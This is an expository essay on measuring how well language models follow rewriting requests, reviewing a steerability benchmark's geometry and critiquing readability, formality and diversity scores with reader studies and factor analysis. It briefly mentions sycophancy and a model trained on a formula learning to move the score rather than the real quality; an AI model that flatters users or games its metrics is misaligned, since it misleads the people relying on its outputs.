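# Can a user's intent be represented as a point in a space of measurable text attributes?

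## A request as a target among text attributes

Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, rewrite text on request. A user might paste in a few paragraphs and type, "Make this harder to read and a little longer." Testing how well a model follows such a request requires a description of what the user wanted that is precise enough to compare with the model's output. One approach represents the request and the output as two points in a space whose axes are measurable properties of text, such as reading difficulty and length. The distance between the points is the model's error.

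Chang, Schnabel and colleagues built a benchmark on this idea in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (2025). The request about reading difficulty and length is their example. They call a model steerable if it reliably satisfies a wide range of specific user goals. A 2024 workshop paper, *Measuring Steerability in Large Language Models*, had already proposed a goal-based measure of this kind for rewriting tasks. The AAAI conference on artificial intelligence published the full 2025 paper in March 2026, in its track on alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend.

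### From a sentence to coordinates

An attribute here is a property of a text that can vary by degree, such as formality or length. An attribute score is the number that a formula, a classifier or a judge assigns to a text for one attribute. Chang and colleagues picked four attributes and scored each by rule: reading difficulty from the length of sentences and words, formality from the mix of parts of speech, lexical diversity from how soon a text starts repeating words, and length from a word count. The four scores give every text a position in a four-dimensional attribute space, which Chang and colleagues call "goal-space".

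Raw scores will not do as coordinates, because a school grade and a word count run on very different scales. So they scored 8,303 texts (news articles, Reddit posts, passages from English novels and recaps of television episodes) and looked at how each score was spread. For each attribute they kept the middle 95% of the texts, set the bottom of that range to 0 and the top to 1, and placed everything in between on a straight line:

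$$z = \frac{\text{raw score} - q_{2.5}}{q_{97.5} - q_{2.5}}$$

Here $q_{2.5}$ and $q_{97.5}$ are the scores that cut off the lowest and highest 2.5% of texts. Scores below this range become 0, and scores above it become 1. The table below gives the ranges, with the last column calculated by division.

| Attribute | Raw score at 0 | Raw score at 1 | A step of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading difficulty (US school grade) | 2.8 | 12.9 | 1.0 grade |
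| Formality | 40.4 | 69.1 | 2.9 points |
| Lexical diversity | 44.8 | 128.5 | 8.4 points |
| Length (words) | 78 | 1,509 | 143 words |

The rescaling treats changes of one school grade, about three points of formality and 143 words as equally large. These equivalences come from the texts in the sample, without any input from users, and a sample of legal contracts would have produced different ones. The rescaling also cuts off scores at the ends of the range, which hides some changes. In one rewrite that Chang and colleagues print, the raw formality score falls to 39.4, which is rescaled to 0, and an even more casual version would also have received 0.

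Each request involves three points, which are the source (the text before rewriting), the target (what the user wants), and the output (the text the model returns). If the user doesn't mention an attribute, the target keeps the source's value on that axis. For example, a request that doesn't mention formality is also a request to leave formality unchanged.

In the prompts that Chang and colleagues wrote for their benchmark, "slightly" means a change of less than 0.2 and "much" means a change of more than 0.5, with no modifier for changes in between. The smallest change they request is 0.1. If "a little" in the opening request means what their "slightly" means, the target is two to five school grades higher than the source and 143 to 286 words longer. That would make a 1,000-word article a little longer, but it would more than double the length of a 100-word note.

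The words thus specify a small region of possible targets, and any single point inside it is somewhat arbitrary. Chang and colleagues therefore sort both the requested and the achieved positions into the bands that the modifiers imply before reporting results, so that a model is not penalized for treating an unmodified "longer" as 0.3 when the target was 0.4.

### Measuring the miss

Leaving the bands aside, the arithmetic is easiest to follow with two attributes, reading difficulty and formality, written in that order. Suppose the source is at (0.2, 0.3), which in raw scores is grade 4.8 with a formality of 49.0. The user asks for something harder to read and does not mention formality, so the target is (0.6, 0.3), or grade 8.9 with formality still at 49.0. The model returns a text at (0.5, 0.6), which is grade 7.9 with a formality of 57.6. The text rose by about three of the four grades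 needed to reach the target, but it also gained 8.6 points of formality that the user did not ask for.

Write $z_0$ for the source, $z^*$ for the target and $\hat z$ for the output. Steering error is the straight-line distance between target and output:

$$\lVert z^* - \hat z \rVert = \sqrt{(0.6-0.5)^2 + (0.3-0.6)^2} = \sqrt{0.10} \approx 0.316$$

This number combines two kinds of error, doing too little of what the user asked and doing something else as well. To separate them, Chang and colleagues split the error into a part along the line from source to target, which is the requested direction, and a part at right angles to it. In the example the requested direction is horizontal, so the error is 0.1 along the line and 0.3 across it.

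Miscalibration is the part of the error along the line, divided by the length of the requested move. Here the requested move was 0.4, so miscalibration is 0.1 / 0.4 = 0.25. The measure has no sign, so an output at 0.7 on reading difficulty, which overshoots by 0.1, would also score 0.25.

Orthogonality is the part of the model's move perpendicular to the requested direction, divided by the length of the whole move. Zero is best. The model moved from (0.2, 0.3) to (0.5, 0.6), a distance of 0.424, and the perpendicular part was 0.3, so its orthogonality is 0.3 / 0.424 ≈ 0.71. This is the sine of the angle between the requested direction and the direction taken, which is 45 degrees in this example.

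Other outputs for the same request show why one number is not enough.

| Output | Position | Steering error | Miscalibration | Orthogonality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harder, and also more formal | (0.5, 0.6) | 0.316 | 0.25 | 0.71 |
| Barely harder, formality unchanged | (0.284, 0.3) | 0.316 | 0.79 | 0 |
| Exactly as hard as requested, but more formal | (0.6, 0.616) | 0.316 | 0 | 0.62 |
| A copy of the source | (0.2, 0.3) | 0.4 | 1 | 0 |

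Miscalibration and orthogonality each mean little without the other. The first three outputs are equally far from the target, yet a user would probably have a different complaint about each. The copy has a perfect orthogonality score of zero because it doesn't move (strictly, the formula divides by zero here, and Chang and colleagues treat copying as a trivial way to minimise the measure). An output that moved in the wrong direction, becoming easier to read with no change in formality, would also have an orthogonality of zero, but its miscalibration would be above 1.

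The two measures have different denominators, so they also do not add up to steering error in any simple way. A model can improve on both measures on average while its typical steering error stays the same.

Chang and colleagues use orthogonality to measure side effects, meaning changes in attributes that the request did not ask to change. This works when the request names a single attribute, as in the example, but when it names several, orthogonality also rises if those attributes change in the wrong proportions. For instance, if a user wants 0.3 more reading difficulty and 0.15 more length, and the model adds 0.3 of each, orthogonality is 0.32 even though no other attribute has changed. Requests in their main benchmark name three of the four attributes, so a high figure there mixes side effects with requested changes in the wrong proportions.

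### Why a vector and not a grade

Most tests of instruction-following are simpler. They mark an answer right or wrong, rank two answers, or give one score on one scale. In the worked example, a pass-or-fail check for "harder to read" would pass the output, since it gained three grades. A score for reading difficulty alone would show that the model made three quarters of the requested change. Neither would show the extra formality. Chang and colleagues' main complaint is that a single score can conceal shifts in behaviour like this one, which nobody thought to measure. They mention sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with its user, as one harmful shift that could be hidden this way.

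Their other complaint is about which requests end up in a test. Benchmark builders often collect real chat logs or text from the web, which lean towards common requests. People often ask for a text to be more formal and longer but rarely for it to be more formal and shorter, so a model could handle the rare combination badly without much effect on its average score. With coordinates, a tester can spread the targets evenly and include combinations that hardly occur in the logs.

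Chang and colleagues built the benchmark by choosing each target first and then generating a request from a template to match it. They sampled 64 source texts to cover the attribute space roughly evenly and gave each text 32 targets, for 2,048 requests in all. For each target, they chose three of the four attributes at random, moved each up or down by 0.1 to 0.7, and left the fourth unchanged. A model's steerability is measured by its average steering error over the whole set.

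The case for several attributes at once seems the stronger of the two. When Chang and colleagues dropped the even weighting of source texts, the results hardly changed and, if anything, got slightly worse, which suggests that unusual source texts were not the reason the task was difficult. Even coverage also gives "more formal but shorter" the same weight as an everyday request, so the resulting average is better read as a stress test than as an estimate of how often actual users get what they want.

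### What Chang and colleagues claim for it

Chang and colleagues call their choice of scores "illustrative, not normative" and say they do not regard the four formulas as authoritative measures of each attribute, so it would be unfair to read the formulas as a theory of what users want. They chose fixed rules, such as a word count, because anyone can recompute the results. If another language model had done the scoring, a large steering error might have come from the scorer rather than the model under test. The definitions of steering error, miscalibration and orthogonality stay the same whichever scores a later researcher uses.

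They leave several problems to later work. They use only attributes that a program can verify, and set aside goals such as style. They test only single requests, although people often revise over several turns. They also assume that each target is feasible, and cap the requested changes to keep every target between 0 and 1, so a text already at 0.8 on some attribute can go up by at most 0.2.

None of the axes measures meaning, so a model could achieve zero steering error on any target by returning an unrelated text with the right scores. To catch this, Chang and colleagues added a separate check in which a model judge (a language model that rates or compares texts) decided whether the source and output were still versions of the same text. A person reviewed every rejection and a small sample of the acceptances. The check seems sensible, and it shows that even in this benchmark the target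 point isn't enough to distinguish a good rewrite from a bad one.

The paper makes further assumptions in its appendix, where it derives a method for training a model to reduce steering error. It assumes that the attributes are independent and that every target can be reached from every source. Part of the derivation also assumes that people are more likely to prefer one output over another exactly when it lies closer to the target. The paper uses these as working assumptions and does not test them on users, but anyone who takes steering error as a measure of how well a model has served somebody relies on something like them.

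### How often people ask for rewrites

People often ask chatbots to rewrite text. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) classified a representative sample of conversations and found that writing was among the three most common topics, and the most common at work. According to the paper's summary, users ask ChatGPT to modify text they supply in about two-thirds of writing messages, a count that includes translation and critique. Requests to edit or critique text made up roughly a tenth of all messages.

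In *AI in the Enterprise*, Counts, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a model classify 175,274 prompts that office workers sent to Microsoft's M365 Copilot Chat during one week of February 2026. Almost a quarter of all usage was editing text, not counting editing that people do with Copilot inside a document. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) reports a lower share, based on WildChat, a public collection of logged ChatGPT conversations. Of the Australian conversations, 8.07% were about editing or critiquing supplied text, and another 9.06% were translation.

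People also ask a model to change what it has just written. Kikuta (2026), in *Edit Recommendation*, searched 97,965 screened WildChat conversations for such requests and kept the 18,992 in which three passes of a language model identified the same request. Because of this filtering, the count does not estimate how common such requests are. Many of them concern computer code.

All these categories are broader than "move this text along some attributes". One of Kikuta's users had an e-mail requesting a training session polished, then wanted it to add that the session could take place during the team's regular Monday meeting. No change in formality or length expresses that request, because the target has to contain a fact.

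Chang and colleagues searched chat logs for requests that fit their four attributes and found examples of each. Lexical diversity was the hardest to find. Searches for "diverse vocabulary" or "variety of words" turned up nothing usable, and the examples they list came from users who complained that a text was repetitive. The same search found requests to make a text more polite, more dramatic or "more human", and one to make it "more awesome". Chang and colleagues classify "more awesome", along with "improve" and "edit", as underspecified because these requests leave open attributes that the user may still care about. A keyword search shows that all these requests occur, but not how common each one is.

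### What has to be true of the user and the text

The geometry works for any set of numbers assigned to a text. But a point in that space represents what a user wants only if several assumptions about language and people are true, and those assumptions cannot be tested with the formulas.

1. The scores have to be valid. When the reading-difficulty score rises by four grades, readers should find the text correspondingly harder. Psychologists call this construct validity, the degree to which a score measures the quality it is named after.
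2. The axes have to be separable. A writer must be able to raise reading difficulty while formality stays where it was, or else the target in the worked example asks for a text that cannot exist and the "side effect" is no fault of the model's.
3. Words have to fix coordinates, at least roughly. The benchmark starts with a target and produces the wording, but a model in ordinary use has only the wording, and two people who type "a little longer" may have different lengths in mind.
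4. Distance has to track dissatisfaction. An output at 0.3 from the target should bother the user more than one at 0.2, whichever direction the error takes and whichever attribute it falls on.
5. The target has to exist beforehand. If the user works out what they want only while reading the draft, there was no point for the model to miss when it wrote that draft.
6. Nothing important can be missing from the axes. Facts, meaning, humour and voice all matter to people who ask for rewrites, and a text can land exactly on the target and still be one that the user throws away.

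## Do the scores measure the quality the user names?

Reading difficulty has the longest research record of the four attributes in the benchmark. Researchers have fitted formulas to it since the 1940s, and some have also rewritten texts using plain-writing rules that lower the score, then tested whether readers understood more. That makes it a good attribute for checking construct validity, in this case whether the difficulty changes when the score does.

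### A formula fitted to eighteen passages

Chang and colleagues score reading difficulty with the Flesch-Kincaid grade level, which combines two averages:

$$\text{grade} = 0.39 \times \frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}} + 11.8 \times \frac{\text{syllables}}{\text{words}} - 15.59$$

Adding ten words per sentence raises the Flesch-Kincaid grade by 3.9, and adding one syllable to every ten words raises it by about 1.2. Nothing else in the text affects the grade, so shuffling the words within each sentence would not change it.

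The weights come from the US Navy. In *Derivation of New Readability Formulas* (1975), Kincaid, Fishburne and colleagues wanted to grade training manuals, many of which were too hard for the sailors who had to use them. They gave 531 enlisted personnel a standard reading test to place each person at a school grade. Each person then read nine of 18 passages from Navy manuals, with every fifth word missing, and tried to fill in the exact words. The researchers assigned each passage the grade at which half the readers filled in at least 35% of the blanks, a score that earlier work had found comparable to 75% on a multiple-choice test. They then used regression to find the weights on sentence length and syllables that best predicted the 18 grades.

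So there is real comprehension data behind the formula, though not much of it, and the fit was loose.

| Passage | Grade from the sailors' scores | Grade from the formula |
|---|---|---|
| Preheating for Welding | 16.1 | 16.7 |
| Personal Appearance of Petty Officers | 7.0 | 7.1 |
| Rope Construction | 16.1 | 11.8 |
| When to Salute | 5.8 | 9.3 |
| Uniforms of the Day | 9.8 | 6.6 |

The formula rates "When to Salute" 2.7 grades harder than "Uniforms of the Day", while the sailors found it four grades easier. Across all 18 passages the average error is 2.1 grades, and on half of them the error is more than 2.5 grades. The correlation between the two sets of grades is about 0.75, which leaves more than 40% of the variation in difficulty unexplained. These same passages determined the formula's weights, so the formula should do best on them.

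On the benchmark's scale, 2.1 grades is a distance of 0.21, a little more than the largest change that "slightly" can describe. The scale also starts at grade 2.8, but the easiest passage the sailors read scored 5.5, so about a quarter of the scale lies below every passage in the data.

Some of this error may cancel out in a rewriting test, because the source and the output share a subject and most of their jargon. But that helps only if the formula also works for revisions of a text, which Kincaid and colleagues did not test.

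### Predicting difficulty and changing it

All 18 passages were finished pieces of writing, and in finished writing long sentences tend to come with other sources of difficulty. Duffy and U'Ren (1982), in *The Role of Word Difficulty and Sentence Length in Text Comprehension*, suggest one reason: a conscientious writer who uses simple words and short sentences may also organise the material well and give examples. Sentence length would then predict difficulty even if it didn't cause any, and an editor who shortened the sentences would lower the grade without making the text easier to understand.

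They tested this on Navy recruits, using eight passages from a standard reading test. In one revision they replaced every word that was not on lists of common words, about a quarter of the content words. In another they split the text into simple sentences with at most two phrases each. In a third they did both. The revisions followed ordinary plain-writing advice and were not designed to lower the formula's grade levels, but those levels fell steeply.

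| Version | Words per sentence | Flesch-Kincaid grade |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 21.3 | 11.5 |
| Simpler vocabulary | 22.0 | 10.1 |
| Simpler sentences | 9.8 | 7.3 |
| Both | 10.2 | 5.5 |

Simplifying the passages barely improved comprehension. In the first experiment, 230 recruits saw the questions before each passage and answered them afterwards. Simpler vocabulary raised correct answers from 60.0% to 63.3%, and simpler sentences gave no improvement. The second experiment gave 571 recruits a tight time limit, on the theory that anyone can get through a hard text with enough time. Among the weakest readers, simpler vocabulary raised the score from 26.0% to 30.7%. The full revision had lowered the passages from about three grades above these readers' level to about two below it, but Duffy and U'Ren judged the effect too small to matter in practice. A third experiment, with 124 recruits,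 used the same kind of fill-in-the-blank test as Kincaid and colleagues. Scores on the original and fully revised versions differed by 1.5 percentage points.

Only the fourth experiment produced a substantial gain. Its 244 recruits had to read each passage and remember it without knowing what the questions would be. Simpler vocabulary improved the weaker readers' performance by 13%, while the stronger readers gained almost nothing. Even here, the formula ranked the revisions incorrectly. Simpler vocabulary lowered the grade by only 1.4, the least of the three revisions, yet recruits did better with that version than with the one that combined both changes, which was six grades below the original.

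Duffy and U'Ren went back to the first and fourth experiments to check the questions, because no revision would have made a difference if recruits could answer them without reading the passage. They compared the eight passages with one another within each version and found that passages with higher grade levels got fewer correct answers. Among the originals, the correlation was −0.70 in the first experiment and −0.57 in the fourth. Among the fully revised passages, it was −0.77 and −0.84. The correlation nearly vanished in the version with only the vocabulary simplified, and all these estimates are rough because there were only eight passages. With the same passages and questions, the formula was fairly good at predicting which passage was harder but poor at predicting what a revision would do.

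Their result fits the few earlier experiments they cite. A 1962 experiment compared versions of a psychology textbook with sentences averaging 38.6 and 15.4 words and found only a marginal difference in comprehension. A 1963 review found six controlled studies of simpler words or sentences, and only one had a positive result, which was for vocabulary.

Wording can still affect difficulty. Duffy and U'Ren expect simplification to help at the extremes, where a reader doesn't know many of the words and the sentences are very complex. They also only made texts easier, and filling a text with rare words can surely make it harder. "Easier to read" can also mean quicker or more pleasant to read. The recruits may have found the short sentences so, but the experiments didn't measure this. Still, a change of six grades is a move of 0.59 on the benchmark's scale, more than enough to count as "much"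 easier, and in most of these tests the readers understood about as much as before.

### When the score becomes the goal

Duffy and U'Ren were trying to help the reader, but someone who only wants a lower grade-level score can do much less. Kincaid and colleagues had already remarked that it is fairly simple to cut sentences in two when a formula includes sentence length. Splitting 20-word sentences in half lowers the score by 3.9 grades, whatever the sentences are about.

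Tanprasert and Kauchak (2021), in *Flesch-Kincaid is Not a Text Simplification Evaluation Metric*, deliberately damaged the output of five text simplification systems, which are programs that rewrite sentences in plainer language. One edit put a full stop at a random place in a sentence, and another replaced the longest word with "the". For a system called Dress-Ls, adding a random full stop to every sentence cut the average Flesch-Kincaid grade from 5.0 to 1.4. Both edits together cut it to 0.2, below first grade, although the resulting text would be hard for anyone to read.

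Other automatic measures did little to reveal the damage. With both edits in every sentence, BLEU, which measures overlap with a simplification written by a person, fell from 0.237 to 0.171. SARI, which also considers the words a system adds, keeps and deletes, fell from 0.363 to 0.360. Adding random full stops to just a tenth of the sentences gave Dress-Ls the best grade of all the systems.

Developers are unlikely to insert random full stops, but a system that learns by trial and error from a score may find a milder version of the same trick. Chang and colleagues trained a small language model by penalising it for steering error on reading difficulty and formality, and two rewrites in their appendix show how much the results of this training depend on the formula.

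In the first, the prompt asked for a news story to be "much more informal" with nothing else changed. The story was about a singer who lost her job as a talent-show judge after accusing a contestant of copying her husband's style. In the trained model's version she is "just totally getting roasted on Twitter". The formality score dropped to the bottom of the scale, as requested. The reading grade, which should have stayed at 9.9, rose to 12.6. Sentences had grown from 23 to 33 words on average, and words had become shorter by 0.1 syllables:

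$$0.39 \times (33 - 23) + 11.8 \times (-0.1) \approx 3.9 - 1.2 = 2.7$$

By the formula, the slang is nearly three grades harder to read than the newspaper's prose. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that this may look counterintuitive and attribute it to filler phrases that lengthen the sentences. They treat it as a real and large side effect. The change in reading difficulty, from 0.703 to 0.970, accounts for nearly all of the rewrite's steering error of 0.267. If readers find the slang version about as easy as the original, the model carried out the request almost perfectly.

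Nobody asked readers how hard they found the text. Run-on slang could be tiring, and some people would find it harder than newspaper English. But the long sentences are mostly short clauses joined by "and" or "but". Splitting each sentence at one of those joins would halve the average length and lower the score by 6.4 grades, to about grade 6. The added full stops are very unlikely to make that much difference to a reader.

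The second rewrite has the opposite problem. The source is a rambling Reddit post about a party, and the request was to make it more formal but easier to read. The trained model used longer words, averaging 1.4 syllables instead of 1.1, which adds about 3.5 grades to the reading level. It also cut the average sentence from 22.5 words to 12.5, which subtracts 3.9, so the text scores as slightly easier. In Duffy and U'Ren's experiments, though, shorter sentences did not reliably improve comprehension, and only vocabulary sometimes made a difference. If that holds here, the rewrite is harder to read than the original, despite its score, because it uses phrases like "relocated" to Toronto "for further education" where the original had "went to study".

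Chang and colleagues warn against generalising from these two examples. The examples are still a reason to be careful with any improvement a model makes by training on the formula, since it may have learned to control the formula's score and not the difficulty of the text.

### The same text for different readers

Even a formula with better ingredients would miss the effect of a reader's prior knowledge if it looked only at the text. McNamara, Kintsch and colleagues (1996), in *Are Good Texts Always Better*, studied coherence, meaning how explicitly a text connects its ideas. In their first experiment, junior high school students read one of three versions of a biology text, and those with the more coherent and more explanatory versions did better. In the second, students read one of four versions that independently varied the links between neighbouring sentences and the links to the overall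 theme. Students who knew little about the subject benefited from a coherent text, while those who knew a lot benefited from the least coherent one.

McNamara and colleagues attribute this advantage to gaps in the text, which make knowledgeable readers work out the missing connections and so understand the text more deeply. The advantage appeared mainly in questions that required inference or problem-solving and in a task where students sorted key words. All students did better with the coherent text on plain recall, according to BYU Editing Research's *How Less Clarity Could Improve Active Processing* (2022).

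This shows that a revision can help one reader and hold back another, and that its effect can depend on what the reader is supposed to do afterwards. A score that assigns one number to each text can't represent either fact. The result doesn't quite show that the gappy text was *easier* for the experts, since they may have learned more from it because it was harder.

The Navy data may show the same thing. The older version of the Fog Count, a readability formula, gave the 18 manual passages an average grade of 12.1, but the sailors' own results put them at 10.9. Kincaid and colleagues attributed the difference partly to the sailors' familiarity with Navy vocabulary and saw this as a reason to fit a formula specifically for Navy use. Chang and colleagues apply the result to novels and Reddit posts.

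The formula can also rate a text as harder after an edit that a beginner needs. Suppose a textbook has two ten-word sentences, the second giving the reason for the first, and an editor joins them with "because". The new sentence has 21 words, so the formula rates the passage more than four grades harder, even though it is now easier for a student who had missed the connection.

A user who types "make this easier to read" usually has a reader in mind, who may not be the user. One person in the chat logs that Chang and colleagues searched wanted every paragraph rewritten for a ninth-grade reading level. A teacher and a specialist could paste in the same text, make the same request in the same words, and need different edits. Both requests start from the same point in attribute space and probably get the same target.

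### Formality and lexical diversity

For formality, Chang and colleagues use a formula that Francis Heylighen and Jean-Marc Dewaele proposed in 1999. It rests on the observation that informal language depends more on context. A listener has to know who is speaking, and when, to understand "she left it here yesterday", whereas a formal report tends to spell such things out. The formula estimates this from parts of speech, each as a percentage of the words in the text:

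$$F = \frac{(\text{nouns} + \text{adjectives} + \text{prepositions} + \text{articles}) - (\text{pronouns} + \text{verbs} + \text{adverbs} + \text{interjections}) + 100}{2}$$

In their appendix, Chang and colleagues swap the labels of the two groups, calling the nouns and the words grouped with them "deictic" (context-dependent), but this doesn't affect the arithmetic.

The formula counts only parts of speech, so the choice of word within each one doesn't affect the score. "Guy" and "gentleman" are both nouns. An invented sentence, "Kindly remit payment forthwith", has one noun, one verb and two adverbs, so it scores 25. Another, "Send the cash to the guy at the door", has three nouns, three articles, two prepositions and one verb, so it scores 89. Both are far too short for a fair measurement, and in longer texts the mix of parts of speech probably follows formality to some extent. But a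 model pushed to change the score can do so without changing what most people would notice. In the slang rewrite, the score fell because interjections rose from 0.1% of words to 7.4%, and adverbs from 4.3% to 14.2%. "Roasted", the most obviously informal word in the text, counts as a verb, just as "criticised" would have.

The score for lexical diversity has a simpler basis. A program reads through the text and tracks the ratio of different words to total words. When this ratio falls below a threshold, generally 0.72, the program marks the end of a stretch and starts counting again. The score is the average length of these stretches in words, so the benchmark's range runs from texts that become repetitive after about 45 words to texts that do so after about 129. This is a reasonable measure of repeated words, but the users in the chat logs who complained about repetition may have meant instead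 that every paragraph made the same point or every sentence opened the same way. Replacing some uses of "dog" with "hound" or "canine" raises the score without fixing either problem.

Length is the one attribute for which the score and the quality are close to identical.

### A second opinion from a small model

Chang and colleagues checked their scores by showing a small language model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, each source text alongside its rewrite. They asked it which was harder to read, more diverse in its language, more verbose and more formal, then compared its answers with the direction each score had moved.

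| Attribute | Agreement between the model judge and the score |
|---|---|
| Length | 84.1% |
| Formality | 73.3% |
| Reading difficulty | 73.2% |
| Lexical diversity | 67.0% |

Guessing would give about 50% agreement, so the scores and the judge seem to measure partly the same thing. When they disagree, we can't tell from these figures which is wrong. Length is the easiest case to check, because anyone can count words. The judge disagreed with the word count 16% of the time, so either it made many mistakes or it did not take "more verbose" to mean "longer". Given that much disagreement even on length, the 27% disagreement on reading difficulty could come largely from the judge, the formula, or both.

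Agreement would not show that the scores measure the named quality either. The model used for the check had also written the rewrites, and a language model may well associate long words with difficulty for the same reason the formula does, because the two go together in ordinary text. The check also tests only the direction of a change. It can't show whether a rise of 0.4 is twice as noticeable as a rise of 0.2, and steering error requires something like that. Most importantly, no readers took part. Chang and colleagues present it as a secondary check, and it is adequate for that purpose.

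### What a validated score would need

Chang and colleagues have a good reply to most of these objections, because their framework does not depend on these four formulas. A well-validated score from a trained model could replace any of them, so a bad formula for reading difficulty does not refute the idea that a request is a point in attribute space.

That reply seems right about the geometry, but it is a weaker defense of the results. Chang and colleagues report that models make a text more formal while making it harder to read. This finding describes how the scores from two formulas changed together, and a different score for either quality might make the effect larger or smaller. The reply also assumes that a validated score is available to replace the formula.

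Some users need to meet a required score, so for them the formula needs no validation. Duffy and U'Ren cite a 1979 survey, which found that two-thirds of the US states requiring clear writing in consumer regulations had specified a readability score. An insurance company's lawyer who has to get a policy under a set grade wants what the formula measures, so steering error on that axis fairly measures the result.

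Everyone else needs a score that tracks how difficult a text is for its readers, and the experiments above suggest how to test one. The test should use revisions of the same text, as Duffy and U'Ren did, because a score that predicts well across different texts may not predict the effect of an edit. It should include rewrites by models trained to optimize the score, since those are the texts where the score is most likely to be wrong. Its designers would have to specify which readers they mean and choose whether to measure comprehension with the text at hand, memory of it afterwards, reading speed or how hard it felt. A score with a typical error of two grades would still be too coarse for the benchmark's smallest requested changes, which are only one grade.

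Such a test would need many readers. Kincaid and colleagues needed 531 people to grade 18 passages, for one kind of reader and one kind of task. Duffy and U'Ren considered reader tests unworkable for the 400,000 pages of manuals that the Navy added or revised each year, and noted that expert judges disagreed when ranking texts by comprehensibility. A more realistic plan is to test readers on a sample of revisions, fit a score to the results, and test readers again whenever a model starts changing the score in a new way.

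## How many attributes there are, and whether they are independent

Four valid scores could still make a poor set of axes if two of them respond to the same quality. The space would then have fewer real dimensions than it appears to have, and an error in that quality would count twice. Chang and colleagues address this in one sentence. They write that their attributes "may be correlated in training data" but that each is "independently manipulable in theory", because word and sentence length determine the reading-difficulty score while the mix of parts of speech determines formality.

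People use "independent" for at least three properties, and that sentence involves all of them:

1. Two attributes are uncorrelated in existing texts, so that a text's formality gives no clue to its difficulty.
2. Two scores have different ingredients, so that nothing one formula counts enters the other.
3. A writer can change one attribute and leave the other where it was.

A writer must be able to change each attribute in the space without changing the others. Chang and colleagues also assume this independence for the training method in their appendix, so that correcting miscalibration never makes orthogonality worse.

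A writer may be able to change one attribute while keeping another fixed even if the two are highly correlated. Height and weight are correlated, but a person can gain weight without growing taller. Low correlations don't guarantee that a writer can do this, and neither does computing the attributes from different things. Word count and letter count are computed from different things, but hardly anyone could double one and keep the other fixed. Only an experiment that changes one attribute can test this directly. Most research on how many attributes prose has starts from correlations instead, which are much easier to collect.

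Correlations also depend on which texts go into the sample. Chang and colleagues found that several of their attributes rise together in the source texts, but some of this may come from how they prepared the data. They took passages from the novels, about a third of the sample, by adding paragraphs until each passage exceeded 30 sentences. Most of these passages therefore have a similar number of sentences, and those with longer sentences have more words. That alone will tend to make length correlate with reading difficulty in these passages. Cutting every passage at 500 words would have removed this link.

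Different inputs are also weak evidence that two scores are independent, because a single edit can change both sets of inputs. Replacing "she" with "the defendant" removes a pronoun and adds an article and a noun, which raises the formality score. It also lengthens the sentence and adds a three-syllable word, which raises the reading-difficulty score.

A score built only from features of one attribute can still correlate with other attributes. *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026) describes a score for second-language speakers of English that uses only features relevant to fluency. It correlates at 0.68 to 0.77 with all ten criteria in the rating scheme, including how logical the speech was. With overall proficiency held constant, the correlation with fluency is still 0.44, but the one with logicality falls to −0.17.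 The score therefore does measure something specific, and the overlap seems to come mostly from speakers who are good, or bad, at everything.

### How factor analysis works

Factor analysis is a statistical method that summarises many correlated measures by a few underlying dimensions, called factors. Suppose a researcher measures four things in a few hundred texts and finds these correlations, which are invented:

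| | Word length | Share of nouns | Sentence length | Clauses per sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word length | 1 | 0.66 | 0.32 | 0.24 |
| Share of nouns | 0.66 | 1 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| Sentence length | 0.32 | 0.24 | 1 | 0.66 |
| Clauses per sentence | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.66 | 1 |

Texts with long words tend to have many nouns, and texts with long sentences tend to have many clauses. The two word attributes are less closely linked to the two sentence attributes, so the four plausibly reflect two underlying differences between texts, one in their words and one in their sentences.

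The method turns this guess into numbers by giving each measure a loading on each factor, which says how strongly the two go together. If the factors are uncorrelated, multiplying two measures' loadings factor by factor and adding the products should give the correlation between the measures. Say that word length has loadings of 0.8 and 0.2, and share of nouns has 0.8 and 0.1. Their correlation should then be

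$$0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.66$$

which matches the table. A program searches for the loadings that come closest to reproducing every correlation at once. Here two factors reproduce all of them exactly, with loadings of 0.2 and 0.8 for sentence length and 0.1 and 0.8 for clauses.

Squaring a measure's loadings and adding them gives the share of its variation that the factors explain. For word length, $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68$, so the two factors explain 68%. Across all four measures they explain 66.5% of the variation, and the rest is noise or specific to one measure.

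The researcher still has to decide how many factors to keep, since adding more always improves the fit a little, and what to call them. The program returns only columns of loadings, so the researcher has to look at "word length, share of nouns" and decide that it means, say, density.

### What researchers found in prose

In *Vectors of Prose Style* (1960), the psychologist John B. Carroll applied this method to 150 passages of about 300 words each. Their sources included novels, sermons, legal documents and some weak high-school compositions. Eight judges with training in English literature rated every passage on 29 scales, such as "florid–plain", and Carroll averaged their ratings. He added 39 objective measures, such as sentence length and the number of pronouns, and correlated all 68 with one another. The analysis indicated seven factors, six of which he could interpret.

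| Carroll's factor | Ratings at its high end | Counts that go with it |
|---|---|---|
| General Stylistic Evaluation | good, pleasant, strong, interesting | none |
| Personal Affect | personal, intimate, emotional | many personal pronouns, short words |
| Ornamentation | florid, wordy, lush, affected | long sentences, clauses and paragraphs |
| Abstractness | subtle, abstract, profound | few numbers, many noun clauses |
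| Seriousness | earnest, serious | few indefinite articles |
| Characterization versus Narration | none | few transitive verbs, few proper nouns |

Carroll calls these six dimensions independent. He says, for instance, that ornamentation is unrelated to whether readers think well of a passage. He notes in a footnote that he used an oblique solution, which lets factors correlate, so his method did not force the dimensions to be independent.

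Carroll's dimensions do not match the benchmark's axes. Long sentences belong to Ornamentation and short words to Personal Affect, but the Flesch-Kincaid grade adds sentence length and word length. His evidence therefore suggests that reading difficulty combines two dimensions. Personal Affect also includes pronouns, which the formality formula subtracts, so a passage full of "I" and "you" will tend to score as both informal and easy, although the two formulas share no inputs.

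The linguist Douglas Biber analysed a much wider range of English in 1988. He used a corpus of about 500 written texts in 15 genres, another of 87 spoken texts, and some letters, according to the University of Bamberg's *Dimensions of English*. Programs counted 67 linguistic features in the texts, and he used no ratings. He kept only loadings above 0.30 in absolute value, according to the University of Bamberg's *Summary* of the method. He used an oblique solution, which allows factors to correlate. It gave seven factors, and Biber interpreted six of them as dimensions, according to *Textual relations in speech and writing* (2012), a chapter of his book that the publisher later put online.

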